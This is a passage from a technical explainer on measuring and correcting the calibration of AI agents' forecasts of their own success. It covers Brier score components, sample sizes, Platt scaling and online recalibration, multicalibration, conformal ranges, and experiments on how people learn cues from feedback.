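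Confusing these parts can lead an operator to pick the wrong source of forecasts. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compared ways of estimating whether a small language model had answered a question correctly. These included asking the model to state its confidence and reading its internal activity with a simple classifier trained on graded answers.

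| | Model's stated confidence | Classifier on internal activity | Base rate every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.012 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The stated confidence has a much lower expected calibration error than the classifier, and their Brier scores are about equal. But recalibration could remove almost none of the stated confidence's error, so its Brier score would stay near 0.15, barely better than always predicting the base rate. Recalibration could lower the classifier's score to about 0.09. About 98% of the questions came from one reading-comprehension dataset, so the classifier's advantage may not hold on other material. On the 164 questions from a second dataset, the classifier did no better than asking the model to grade its answer in a separate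 call.

### How many results it takes

To estimate a success rate *q* within a margin *m* at 95% confidence, an operator needs about

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / m²

independent results. For a rate of 60% and a margin of five points, that is about 370. Halving the margin multiplies the number by four, to nearly 1,500.

Each subgroup needs its own results. In the example, type A needs about 250 results and type B about 370, so an operator who receives equal numbers of each must wait for about 740 tasks. If a kind of task makes up only 2% of the work and succeeds 60% of the time, collecting the 370 or so results it needs takes about 18,500 tasks.

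Forecasts can improve well before that. If an agent forecasts the success rate it has observed over *n* results, its expected Brier score is only q(1 − q)/n higher than if it knew the true rate, q. After 25 results, an agent that forecasts the overall rate would score about 0.25 on average, close to the ideal 0.24 and far below 0.33. With 25 results for each type, an agent that forecasts each type's rate separately would score about 0.21.

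Measuring the remaining error is harder because a short record exaggerates the possible gain. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that Murphy's split, computed from a finite record, overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Suppose an operator sorts 100 tasks into 20 groups of five by a meaningless feature, such as the last digits of the task number. Every group has a true success rate of 60%, but by luck some will show 20% and others 100%. The apparent resolution will average about 0.046, more than the real gain of 0.04 from telling types A and B apart. The operator can avoid this error by fitting the correction on one part of the record and scoring it on another.

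*JUCAL* (2026) explains that collecting more cases reduces the uncertainty that comes from having too little data, while measuring more features of each case reduces the variance that remains. Adding columns to the log for those features can also increase the first kind of uncertainty, because the same results are then spread across more combinations of feature values.

The formula for *n* also assumes that results are independent, but repeated attempts at the same task are not. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work for agents, has 89 tasks with at least five attempts at each, for a total of at least 445 runs. If 445 runs were independent, a 60% success rate would have a margin of error of under five points. But if an agent always solved a given task or always failed it, the repeats would add no information, and the margin would be about ten points. The true margin lies between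 these. The LessWrong post *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* accounted for this clustering and found that 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were small enough to be noise.

### Testing whether removable error is left

An operator can look for removable error by subtracting each forecast from its result, scored 1 or 0. If the forecasts make full use of a piece of information, these errors average zero for every value of it. To test this, the operator can fit a regression that predicts the errors from the columns of the log, then check it on new entries. If the regression still predicts the errors, the agent is not making full use of the logged information.

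The agent that always states 90% has an average error of −0.10 on type A tasks and −0.50 on type B tasks. Correcting its stated figure to 60% brings the overall average error to zero, but the average is still +0.20 on type A and −0.20 on type B, so task type still predicts the error. Once the agent states 80% on type A and 40% on type B, task type no longer predicts the error.

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that language models have usable information that their stated confidence omits. In the study, 12 models attempted 38 kinds of task and then rated, from 1 to 10, their confidence and six other things, such as the effort the task took and their own ability. Adding the effort rating to confidence improved predictions of failure the most. A learned combination of all the ratings had a higher AUROC than confidence alone, by 0.05 for commercial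 models on standard tasks and by 0.17 for open models on hard ones. A plain average of the ratings did worse than confidence alone, so an operator would need recorded results to learn how much weight to give each rating.

Once the operator has tested all the information in the log, they can repeat the test with information that only an outsider has. Suppose the engineer who runs the server supplies a list of the tasks that the fault affected. The errors on type A now average +0.15 without the fault and −0.15 with it, and those on type B average +0.20 and −0.20. The mean of the squares of these four averages is 0.031, which is how much seeing the fault would reduce the mean squared error.

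Often the outsider can't supply such a list but can make a prediction. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this case and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient. The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine, randomly swapped the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge within pairs, and checked whether the swaps made the decisions less accurate. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond the nine facts, swapping should make no difference on average.

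Among 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions usually changed nothing, because the patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. A swap would have made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in only two, so the doctors evidently knew something that the score did not include. Yet overall, their decisions were right for only 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. The doctors had admitted 86% of patients to avoid missing serious cases. An operator therefore has reason not to dismiss a maintainer's guesses about an agent's changes just because the agent's own forecasts are more accurate.

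Exact matches are rare when cases have many features. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead sorts cases into groups within which no program from a chosen set can predict the result much better than chance. Within each group, it measures the covariance between the expert's prediction and the result, which is positive if the two tend to rise and fall together. The paper proves that a simple regression on the expert's prediction beats every program in the set by at least four times the squared covariance, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping.

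The server example reaches this limit exactly. If the engineer predicts 1 when there is no fault and 0 when there is one, the covariance between the prediction and success is 0.075 for type A and 0.10 for type B. Squaring these and multiplying by four gives 0.0225 and 0.04, which average 0.031.

Alur and colleagues tried the method on 500 chest X-rays that were checked for a collapsed lung. Three radiologists did no better on average than eight leading programs. But all eight programs gave a positive result for 148 of the patients, nearly 30%, and in that group the radiologists correctly cleared between 19% and 48% of the healthy patients but missed between 7% and 27% of the sick ones. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, just as the programs did, so any information they added was already in the image. When the method finds that experts add information, the remedy may therefore be a better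 model instead of a new sensor. The study used the majority vote of five other radiologists as the true diagnosis, so some of the advantage could reflect habits that radiologists share.

Showing that an outsider knows something is easier than finding the cases where that knowledge helps. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) re-examined the emergency patients and found that 2,893 of them fell into 669 groups with identical scores on the nine facts. Most groups had only a few patients. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% level would produce about 33 significant results by chance alone.

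The test also assumes that the expert's prediction does not change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change what happens to students. Even then, a positive result shows only that an adviser's actions are related to later outcomes in a way that the college's records do not explain.

Outside information can also improve forecasts without changing any decision. Suppose the operator hands a task to a person whenever the agent's chance of success is below 50%. The agent keeps type A tasks whether their chance is 95% or 65%, so detecting the fault doesn't change who does them. Without a monitor, type B tasks all go to a person because their overall chance is 40%. With a monitor, the agent could keep the type B tasks without the fault, which succeed 60% of the time. If the operator handed over only tasks below 10%, the monitor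 wouldn't change any decisions.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) found the same pattern in X-ray readings by five radiologists for five conditions. It estimated when a reader's opinion should change a program's decision. With a threshold of 50%, the opinions that added more information also tended to matter more for decisions. With a threshold of 83%, the reader's opinion should not have changed the decision in 97% of the cases where reader and program disagreed most. An operator deciding whether to pay for a monitor or a reviewer should therefore consider how many decisions it would change as well as how much it would improve the Brier score.

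### Chance and what nobody has measured

A negative result means only that these tests detected no further information in the log or from the outsider, so the remaining variance may not all be chance. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado note that the "irreducible" part of an error is relative to what the forecaster observes, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that what counts as reducible depends on which data someone will collect. The 0.169 in the example is the variance given the type of task and the state of the server, and another measurement might lower it further.

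Tests of coding agents have had a problem similar to the hidden server fault. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. An evaluator who had not recorded the resources could easily have attributed the difference to luck or to the model. Terminal-Bench's developers later ran its tasks with far more resources than the tasks needed, to find limits on time, memory and processing power that would not affect the results. Version 4.0, which uses the new limits, has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, although the update also repaired some tasks and removed others that had become too easy.

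## Correcting overconfidence from a running record

Outcome feedback corrects overconfidence more easily than any other error in a self-prediction. The operator can fit a recalibration rule using only a record of past forecasts and results, without knowing why the agent is overconfident.

### Fitting a correction to past results

Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999, is a widely used rule of this kind. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% forecast has log-odds of 0, a 90% forecast 2.2 and a 10% forecast −2.2. The rule multiplies the stated log-odds by one number, adds another, and converts the result back into a probability:

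corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

Gupta and Ramdas (2023) explain in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that if the agent's forecasts lie too close to 0% and 100%, a value of *a* between 0 and 1 pulls them towards the middle. If the forecasts are too high across the board, a negative *b* lowers them all. The operator picks the values of *a* and *b* that make the recorded results most probable.

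For Agent B in the first section, a = 1.33 and b = −2.51 turn forecasts of 90% into 60% and 70% into 20%, the rates at which maintainers merged those changes. The same rule turns 80% into 34%, although the agent has never stated 80%. The rule keeps forecasts in the same order, so AUROC does not change.

A short record can produce an extreme correction rule. After ten successes and no failures, the best-fitting rule would make every later forecast nearly certain. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) describes Platt's safeguard, which counts each success as (N + 1)/(N + 2) instead of 1, where N is the number of successes. With ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The operator should also fit the rule to results that weren't used to train the forecaster, because forecasts look better on cases from the training data.

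Isotonic regression assumes only that tasks with higher forecasts succeed at least as often as tasks with lower ones. For example, an agent might make 20 forecasts each at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and succeed on 30%, 45%, 35% and 60% of those tasks. The tasks it rated at 80% did worse than those it rated at 70%, so the method merges the two groups and replaces both forecasts with their combined success rate, 40%. It repeats this until success rates no longer fall as forecasts rise. The result can follow any rising curve, but it takes more data to estimate than the two parameters of Platt scaling.

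Neither method can correct the forecasts of an agent whose 70% forecasts come true more often than both its 60% and 90% forecasts. On such data, Platt scaling stays miscalibrated no matter how long the record is. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt scaling becomes calibrated as the data grow, but only under certain conditions.

Platt scaling needs little data because it estimates only two numbers. It also doesn't depend on the cause of the overconfidence. One agent may state 90% because it underrates the difficulty of its tasks, and another because it doesn't know how strict the tests are. If both succeed 60% of the time, the same correction works for both. Even when developers change a model's weights to make its stated confidence more accurate, much of the gain can come from this simple adjustment. *Can an Agent Learn to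 Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) found this for an agent that rarely succeeded.

### Updating the correction after each result

An operator can also adjust the two numbers after every result, starting from a = 1 and b = 0, which leaves forecasts unchanged. If *x* is the stated log-odds, *p* the corrected probability and *y* the result (1 or 0), the update is

new a = a − step × (p − y) × x

new b = b − step × (p − y).

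With a step of 0.1, one failure after a 90% forecast changes *a* to 0.80 and *b* to −0.09, so the rule corrects the next 90% forecast to 84%. A success would have raised it only to 90.5%. If the agent's 90% forecasts succeed 60% of the time, the updates after successes and failures cancel out on average once the rule corrects 90% to 60%. Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, apply an update of this kind to the stated confidence of language-model agents that bid for parts of a task. Where they have no reliable feedback, they use a fixed correction.

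Isotonic regression has no such simple step, but an operator can refit it at intervals, for example after every hundred results.

Gupta and Ramdas use a more efficient update and prove a guarantee that holds for any sequence of results. It limits how much the update's total log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily, can exceed that of the best fixed *a* and *b* chosen in hindsight. The limit grows only logarithmically with the number of forecasts, so going from a thousand forecasts to a million doubles the logarithmic term.

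Updating the correction matters because of drift, a change over time in the relation between what a system observes and what happens. A correction based only on the stated number can go out of date even if the agent and each kind of task stay the same. The earlier agent that always states 90% succeeds 60% of the time when type A and type B tasks are equally common, but only 50% of the time if the harder type B grows to three quarters of the work.

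In one simulation, Gupta and Ramdas trained a forecaster on the first 1,000 of 6,000 cases, whose inputs drifted slowly towards values absent from the training data. The correction barely altered the forecasts at first. It failed in the middle period, when the forecasts carried almost no information about the results, and the best it could do was give every case a probability between 20% and 40%. By the end, the forecasts were the opposite of the truth, and the correction reversed them with a negative *a*.

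### Calibration on any sequence

The guarantee for online Platt scaling compares it only with other Platt corrections, which may all be bad. In the worst case, outcomes depend on the forecast itself. For example, if a task succeeds whenever the final forecast is 50% or lower and fails whenever it is higher, any forecaster that follows a fixed procedure will be wrong by at least 50 points every time.

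Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated on any sequence of results. This holds even if an opponent who knows the method and every past forecast chooses the results, as long as the opponent chooses each one before seeing the forecast drawn for that round. According to Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, several journals rejected the paper because the result "cannot be true", and the paper appeared seven years after the first report of the result.

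Hart's short proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker" who decides each day's weather, possibly at random. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy could be calibrated by working out each day's chance of rain and stating it to the nearest 10%. Over many days, the frequency of rain would closely match the forecasts. This works for any strategy the rainmaker might use. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that in a finite game with randomised strategies, if a player can reach a certain score against every strategy when they know it in advance, they also have a single strategy that guarantees that score against all of them. The forecaster can therefore be calibrated without knowing the rainmaker's strategy.

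The proof gives an expected average error of at most 1/N after N³ forecasts, or ten percentage points after a thousand forecasts and one after a million. The bound on the total error therefore grows as T^(2/3), where T is the number of forecasts. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) gives bounds that grow more slowly. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) shows that a forecaster can avoid random forecasts if it may state two nearby numbers and only the better one counts.

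A forecaster can satisfy the theorem and still be useless, like Agent A in the first section, which gave the base rate every time. Gupta and Ramdas point out that methods of the Foster–Vohra type, which use only past results, end up with forecasts close to the average so far.

### Calibration without losing information

A finished record of forecasts can easily be recalibrated without losing the information in them. Foster and Hart (2022) proved in *Calibeating* that an equally simple rule works while results are still arriving. The rule replaces each forecast with the success rate on *earlier* occasions when the agent stated the same number. In the long run, this "calibeats" the original forecasts, meaning that it lowers their Brier score by the whole of its reliability term (their calibration error), whatever the sequence of results.

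A forecaster who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry days separates the two perfectly but gives the wrong probabilities. After one day of each kind, the rule corrects the forecasts to 100% and 0%. When results are less predictable, estimating the frequencies from the record adds some error. For the agent that always states 90% and succeeds 60% of the time, knowing the true rate from the start would reduce squared error by an average of 0.09 per forecast. Over the first 100 independent results, the rule reduces it by about 0.077 per forecast on average.

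Gupta and Ramdas combine this idea with online Platt scaling. Their method corrects the agent's forecast with the current *a* and *b*, places the result in one of ten bins, and outputs the past success rate for that bin. If earlier tasks with corrected forecasts between 70% and 80% succeeded 85% of the time, it outputs 85%. The first stage keeps the information in the agent's forecast and adjusts to drift, and the bins correct errors that Platt's curve cannot fit. A second, randomised version produces forecasts that are calibrated on any sequence, as in Foster and Vohra's theorem, but still use the agent's information about each task.

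### Calibration within overlapping groups

Forecasts that are right on average can still be wrong for particular kinds of work. Consider an agent that always states 50% and succeeds on half of its tasks, which come in four equally common kinds:

| | Urgent | Not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Database work | 20% succeed | 50% succeed |
| Other work | 50% succeed | 80% succeed |

Database tasks succeed 35% of the time and other tasks 65%, so the operator lowers the forecasts for database work by 15 points and raises the rest by 15. The operator then finds that urgent tasks still succeed 15 points less often than forecast and non-urgent tasks 15 points more often. After a second correction, the forecasts are right for all four combinations of task type and urgency. Computer scientists use the term multicalibration for calibration within many groups, including overlapping ones. Full multicalibration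 also requires the forecasts to be right at each stated probability within each group.

Correcting the confidence for one group of tasks can make it less accurate for another, so the operator has to keep checking. The process eventually ends, because each correction lowers the Brier score on the record by the group's share of tasks times the square of its gap. If the operator ignores gaps below five percentage points and groups smaller than a tenth of the tasks, every correction lowers the score by at least 0.00025, and the score cannot fall below zero.

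This approach helps only with groups someone has thought to record. Small groups can show gaps by chance, so the operator should confirm each correction on new results.

### Ranges that adapt to drift

When an agent predicts a quantity about its own work, such as how many hours a repair will take, it can give a range. An operator may want 90% of these ranges to contain the true time. Conformal inference is a statistical method for building such ranges from the errors in past forecasts. It finds the distance that covered 90% of those errors and extends the range that far on each side of the new forecast. This works if new tasks resemble old ones, but if repairs become less predictable, more than 10% of the ranges will miss the true time.

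Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by adjusting the 10% setting after each result:

new setting = old setting + step × (target error − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target error of 0.10 and a step of 0.02, one miss lowers the setting from 0.10 to 0.082, so the next range is wide enough to cover 91.8% of past errors. One hit raises it to 0.102 and makes the next range slightly narrower. A miss cancels nine hits, so the setting holds steady only when one range in ten misses.

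Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run miss rate reaches the target for any sequence of data. If the setting falls below zero, the range becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss, so the setting rises again. If it rises above one, the range is empty and must miss, so the setting falls. Because the setting stays within bounds, the average miss rate has to approach the target. In this example, the average after T forecasts is within 46/T of the target. That is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts, but 46 points after 100, which is too loose to be of much use.

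A larger step makes the setting react faster but also makes it less stable. With a step of 0.02, six misses in a row move the setting from 0.10 to below zero. With the step of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it takes 23. Even when conditions are stable, chance hits and misses typically move the setting by about 0.03 around its target with the larger step, and by about half that with the smaller one. The best step depends on how fast conditions are changing, which the operator usually doesn't know.

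The long-run guarantee is also of little use for judging the next case. A system that gave infinitely wide ranges nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would miss exactly 10% of the time. More realistically, the misses could all fall on database repairs. When Gibbs and Candès forecast the volatility of share prices, their method kept its miss rate near 10% over two-year periods, while a version with a fixed setting failed on Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the theory to shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift to be known, but an average over a period still doesn't identify which cases will miss.

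### A test on harder tasks

Armstrong (2026), in *MARGIN*, compared several online corrections when language models moved to harder work. The MARGIN method, first posted in May 2026, divides stated confidence into three bands and tracks each model's recent accuracy and average confidence in each band. If a model has recently been right 60% of the time in a band where its confidence averaged 90%, the method multiplies its next forecast in that band by 0.60/0.90, which turns a 90% forecast into 60%. Each new result gets a weight of 4%, so the memory is about 25 results long. When a band has few results, the correction also draws on the model's results in the other bands.

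In two tests, nine models first answered fairly easy coding problems, from either HumanEval or MBPP, and then problems from the hard part of BigCodeBench. In a third, they moved from science and mathematics questions to harder business questions. All the methods received the same results and kept what they had learned when the tasks changed. The table gives expected calibration error after the change, in percentage points.

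| | HumanEval to BigCodeBench | MBPP to BigCodeBench | Science to business questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 66.79 | 66.79 | 18.70 |
| Success rate over the last 200 results | 43.51 | 40.44 | 6.87 |
| Online Platt scaling | 15.32 | 13.42 | 3.17 |
| MARGIN | 12.99 | 11.89 | 2.85 |

On the two coding changes, MARGIN's error was 2.33 and 1.53 points lower than online Platt scaling's. On the business questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Both methods removed most of the error, and the gap between them is small by comparison. The version of Platt scaling in this test worked on raw confidence instead of log-odds and used a simpler update than Gupta and Ramdas recommend, so the result doesn't show that MARGIN would beat theirs.

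Long memory explains much of the 200-result average's poor performance. No model had more than 142 usable results on the hard problems, so the average always included some easy ones. MARGIN also did badly with a long memory. When Armstrong cut the weight of each new result from 4% to 0.5%, MARGIN's error after the move from HumanEval rose from 13 points to 47. Raising the weight from 4% to 8% lowered the error to 10 points, but a weight of 32% gave an error of 16 because the correction followed chance results too closely. In another experiment, Armstrong kept the HumanEval answers but made the tests stricter, and 8% did worse than 4%.

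Armstrong proves that if the correction reacts more strongly to failures than to successes, as a cautious operator might want, the estimate will be wrong even when nothing changes. For example, if failures count twice as much as successes, the estimate for a model with a true success rate of 60% will settle at about 43%.

MARGIN did less well when it started with no record. On BigCodeBench alone, four of the five simpler methods, including online Platt scaling and the plain average, had lower errors. MARGIN also needed every model's results. When each method received results only for the model it rated highest, MARGIN's error on the coding changes rose to 46 and 42 points. An operator who checks only the answers they use therefore cannot expect the accuracy in the table.

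### When to restart the record

A correction fitted to one agent may not suit another. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, September 2026) tested this with a program that monitors a coding agent's first steps and predicts whether the run will succeed. The program stops the run once its confidence reaches 95%, which saves money if that confidence is justified. Cao trained and calibrated the program on some agents and applied it to others, using nearly 5,000 runs by ten models on 500 software tasks.

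The program's calibration mostly carried over between agents. When the same program judged two new agents, its calibration errors for the two typically differed by 1.8 points for predictions of success and 3.9 points for predictions of failure, below the five points Cao had set in advance as a sign of a broad problem. But two errors persisted across training groups and samples of tasks. After adjustment for each agent's overall success rate, predictions of success for GPT-5 mini were 13.8 points too high, and predictions of failure for Claude Opus 4.6 were 11.1 points too high. Before that adjustment, the program was about 97% confident on average when it predicted success for GPT-5 mini, but only 78% of those runs succeeded. Averaged over all ten models, the gap for predictions of success was 1.9 points.

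On a second benchmark, TerminalBench, the program never confidently predicted that GPT-5 mini would succeed, and its results for Opus 4.6 were too uncertain to confirm the error. The audit also examined an outside observer's forecasts rather than an agent's own. Cao's advice to check calibration directly on each new agent is still sensible, because an average over old agents can hide a large error on the new one.

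Corrections may also fail to carry over to new kinds of work. On a test of scientific programming, Zhou and colleagues' auction system solved 44.4% of subproblems, compared with 44.2% for its stronger model alone. They suggest that the gain was small because they had fitted the correction to competitive programming.

An operator should start a new record after changing the model, because the new model may err in the opposite direction, as Claude Opus 5 did when it underrated its own work. Rewording the request for a forecast or changing the tests that decide success also calls for a new record, because the old forecasts or results are no longer comparable with the new ones. The old entries are worth keeping, labelled with the version that produced them. Gradual drift does not require a new record, because a correction based on recent entries will follow it, even when the forecasts themselves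 cause the drift.

The operator can use the old correction provisionally while checking it against the new agent's first results. If the corrected forecasts average 60% and the agent succeeds on 40 of its first 50 tasks, that is ten more successes than expected. Chance alone typically produces a difference of three or four, so the operator should drop the old correction. High forecasts need a separate check, as they did for GPT-5 mini, but this check requires few results. If the true chance of success is 97%, four or more failures in 20 such tasks will occur only about 0.3% of the time.

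## Learning which signs predict success: experiments with people

Recalibration corrects the probabilities an agent states, but it usually doesn't change how the agent ranks its tasks. To rank tasks better, the agent has to learn which cues predict success and how much weight to give each one. Psychologists have studied how well people learn this from outcomes since the 1950s, in cue-learning experiments.

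*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) reports an unusually large experiment, with 972 students. On each trial, a screen showed a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars. The student had three seconds to predict whether a left or a right arrow would come next. The correct arrow then appeared for two seconds, the screen cleared, and a new figure followed almost at once. Each student did 300 trials.

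The computer chose the arrows at random, with odds that depended on the figure. In one version of the task, only one feature, either the shape or the bars, helped predict the arrow. A student who always followed that feature would be right on about 82% of trials.

Many experiments use numbers instead of shapes. *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* (Klayman, 1983) describes the usual form. A person sees three cues, such as A = 4, B = 6 and C = 1, predicts the length of a line, and then sees the true length. The length follows a fixed rule plus a random amount. In several well-known studies, the random amount accounted for 12% to 75% of the variation.

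### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed treating the result and the person's prediction as two functions of the same cues. In the usual version of this "lens model", a researcher fits two regressions. One finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the results, and the other finds the weighted sum that best reproduces the person's predictions. In 1964, Ledyard Tucker published an equation that connects them:

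achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²).

Every term is a correlation:

- Achievement is the correlation between the person's predictions and the results.
- Re, the predictability of the environment, is the correlation between the results and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs, the person's consistency, is the correlation between the person's predictions and the weighted sum that best reproduces them.
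- G, or matching, is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 if the person gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the results and of the predictions that the two regressions leave unexplained. It can be positive if the person uses a cue that the researcher left out, or a curved relationship that a weighted sum misses.

Suppose an agent predicts how many hours its repairs will take from two cues, the number of files affected and the age of the code. If Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.8, G is 0.9 and C is 0, its achievement is 0.43. Perfect weighting alone (G = 1) would raise this to 0.48, and perfect consistency alone (Rs = 1) would raise it to 0.54. Both together would raise it to 0.6, the most that any weighted sum of these two cues can achieve. An agent that also used information missing from the researcher's list could do better than the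 equation's first term suggests. With C at 0.3, the second term would add 0.14 to the original 0.43.

Achievement measures something closer to discrimination than to calibration. If the agent added ten hours to every forecast, its achievement would stay the same.

Matching can be close even when the weights are inexact. Suppose the two cues are unrelated to each other, vary equally, and should be weighted 2 to 1. An agent that weighted them equally would still have a G of 0.95, compared with 0.89 if it used only the stronger cue and 0.45 if it used only the weaker one. Klayman cites Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan's advice to know which variables to look at "and then know how to add", which fits these numbers.

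*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens model results for 259 tasks from 78 papers. The averages were 0.55 for achievement, 0.81 for matching, 0.80 for consistency and 0.79 for predictability. People therefore lost accuracy both by weighting cues wrongly and by applying their own weights inconsistently.

### How well people learn from outcomes

Much of the early evidence suggested that people learn poorly from outcome feedback. In a 1981 study by Hoffman, Earle and Slovic, the best use of three cues would have given a correlation of 0.94 between predictions and results. Klayman reports that the average participant's correlation was 0.21 after 200 trials with outcome feedback. Hammond, Summers and Deane had concluded in 1973 that outcome feedback could even hinder learning. In a 1980 review, Berndt Brehmer wrote that people "do not learn optimal strategies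 from experience", even with massive practice. He thought this was because they lack adequate ways of thinking about chance.

But chance accounted for only 12% of the variation in the Hoffman study, so it can't explain the result. The rule added sine curves of the three cues, so as a cue increased, the line could get longer up to some point and then shorter. Hammond, Summers and Deane used the same kind of rule. When researchers told people the shapes of the curves, people could apply them.

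People have done much better with straight-line relationships. In a 1978 experiment by Brehmer and Kuylenstierna, each of two cues had a straight-line relationship with the result, and the best attainable correlation was 0.80. Participants passed 0.70 after 60 trials, although chance accounted for 36% of the variation, three times as much as in the Hoffman study. Comparisons between experiments are always imperfect, but this one suggests that the curves hindered learning more than the noise did.

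Karelaia and Hogarth found much the same across their 259 tasks. The predictability of a task (Re) had almost no correlation with how well people weighted the cues (−0.01) or how consistently they applied their weights (0.08). Noise still lowered achievement, because it lowers Re. In studies of real-world judgments, though, people were more consistent when the task was more predictable.

Castellan's students also learned from outcomes. In the version with one useless feature, those who received only outcome feedback were right on 61% of the first 100 trials and 74% of the last 100. By then they had learned which feature mattered. Their answers hardly depended on the useless feature, and they chose the arrow that the useful one favoured about 88% of the time. They could only have learned this from the outcomes, because nothing about a triangle suggests a left or a right arrow. Following the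 useful feature every time would have raised their accuracy by another eight percentage points.

In a second version, both features carried some information, but the best strategy was still to follow the stronger one, which would have been right about 80% of the time. Students' accuracy rose from 64% to 71%. They kept giving weight to the weaker feature even when it conflicted with the stronger one.

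### Telling people about the task and about themselves

An experimenter who knows the task can also give people task feedback. In 1965, Todd and Hammond told people how well each cue predicted the result, using figures. Castellan reviewed early studies in which cues and results were numbers and concluded that such information generally helped.

Most of Castellan's own students received a message every 10 or 20 trials, in addition to the outcomes. Depending on the group, the message gave the correct weights for the cues, the weights the student seemed to be using, both, or the student's percentage of correct answers. None of these messages systematically raised accuracy, and seeing the weights made students slower to settle on the likelier answers.

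Some of the messages were noisy because they used only the last 10 or 20 trials. Over 20 trials, a useless cue will typically show a correlation of about 0.2 with the result, positive or negative, by chance. The messages also omitted the direction of each cue, so a student told that "shape" had a weight of 0.6 still could not tell whether triangles went with the left arrow or the right one. Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009), in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*, tested whether this omission explained why extra feedback had failed in tasks of this type. In three experiments, feedback improved learning if it helped people infer each cue's direction.

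Karelaia and Hogarth compared kinds of feedback across experiments that measured people before and after practice. The table shows the change in matching multiplied by consistency (G·Rs), which leaves out how predictable the task is.

| Feedback | Number of tasks | Level at the start | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Outcomes | 92 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| The person's own use of the cues | 25 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
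| How cues relate to results | 19 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Differences between the experiments could explain why outcome feedback looks worse than no feedback in the table. People who started lower had more room to improve, and the experiments also differed in their cues and length. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that information about the task added roughly 0.1 to the gain, while neither outcomes nor information about people's own habits had a detectable effect. No kind of feedback had a detectable effect on achievement itself. The comparison group had only ten tasks, so these results are weak evidence that people learn nothing from outcomes, and the students who learned Castellan's arrows are a clear counterexample.

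The same analysis suggests that practice helps most when cues overlap, as they do in most real work. For example, a change that touches many files also tends to be long. Where cues overlapped strongly, G·Rs averaged 0.83 in experiments that let people learn and 0.46 in those that did not. Where cues were unrelated, the averages were 0.73 and 0.72. However, each average for strongly overlapping cues comes from only about a dozen tasks.

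People who state probabilities also have to learn how confident to be. Stone and Opel's art-slide experiment showed that this is a separate skill. In the experiment, 84 students judged 100 slides, received one of three treatments, and then judged 100 more. One group got a few minutes of personal advice based on a graph of their calibration, another heard a half-hour lecture on the features of each art period, and the third did an unrelated task.

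| | Advice on calibration | Art history lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hard slides | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Overconfidence, hard slides (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Correct, easy slides | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Overconfidence, easy slides (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
| Brier score, hard slides | 0.29 → 0.26 | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.29 → 0.27 |

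On the easy slides, the lecture raised students' accuracy by 7 percentage points but their confidence by about 14. An agent's confidence may also rise more than its accuracy when an operator gives it a new cue, so the operator should expect to refit the correction for overconfidence.

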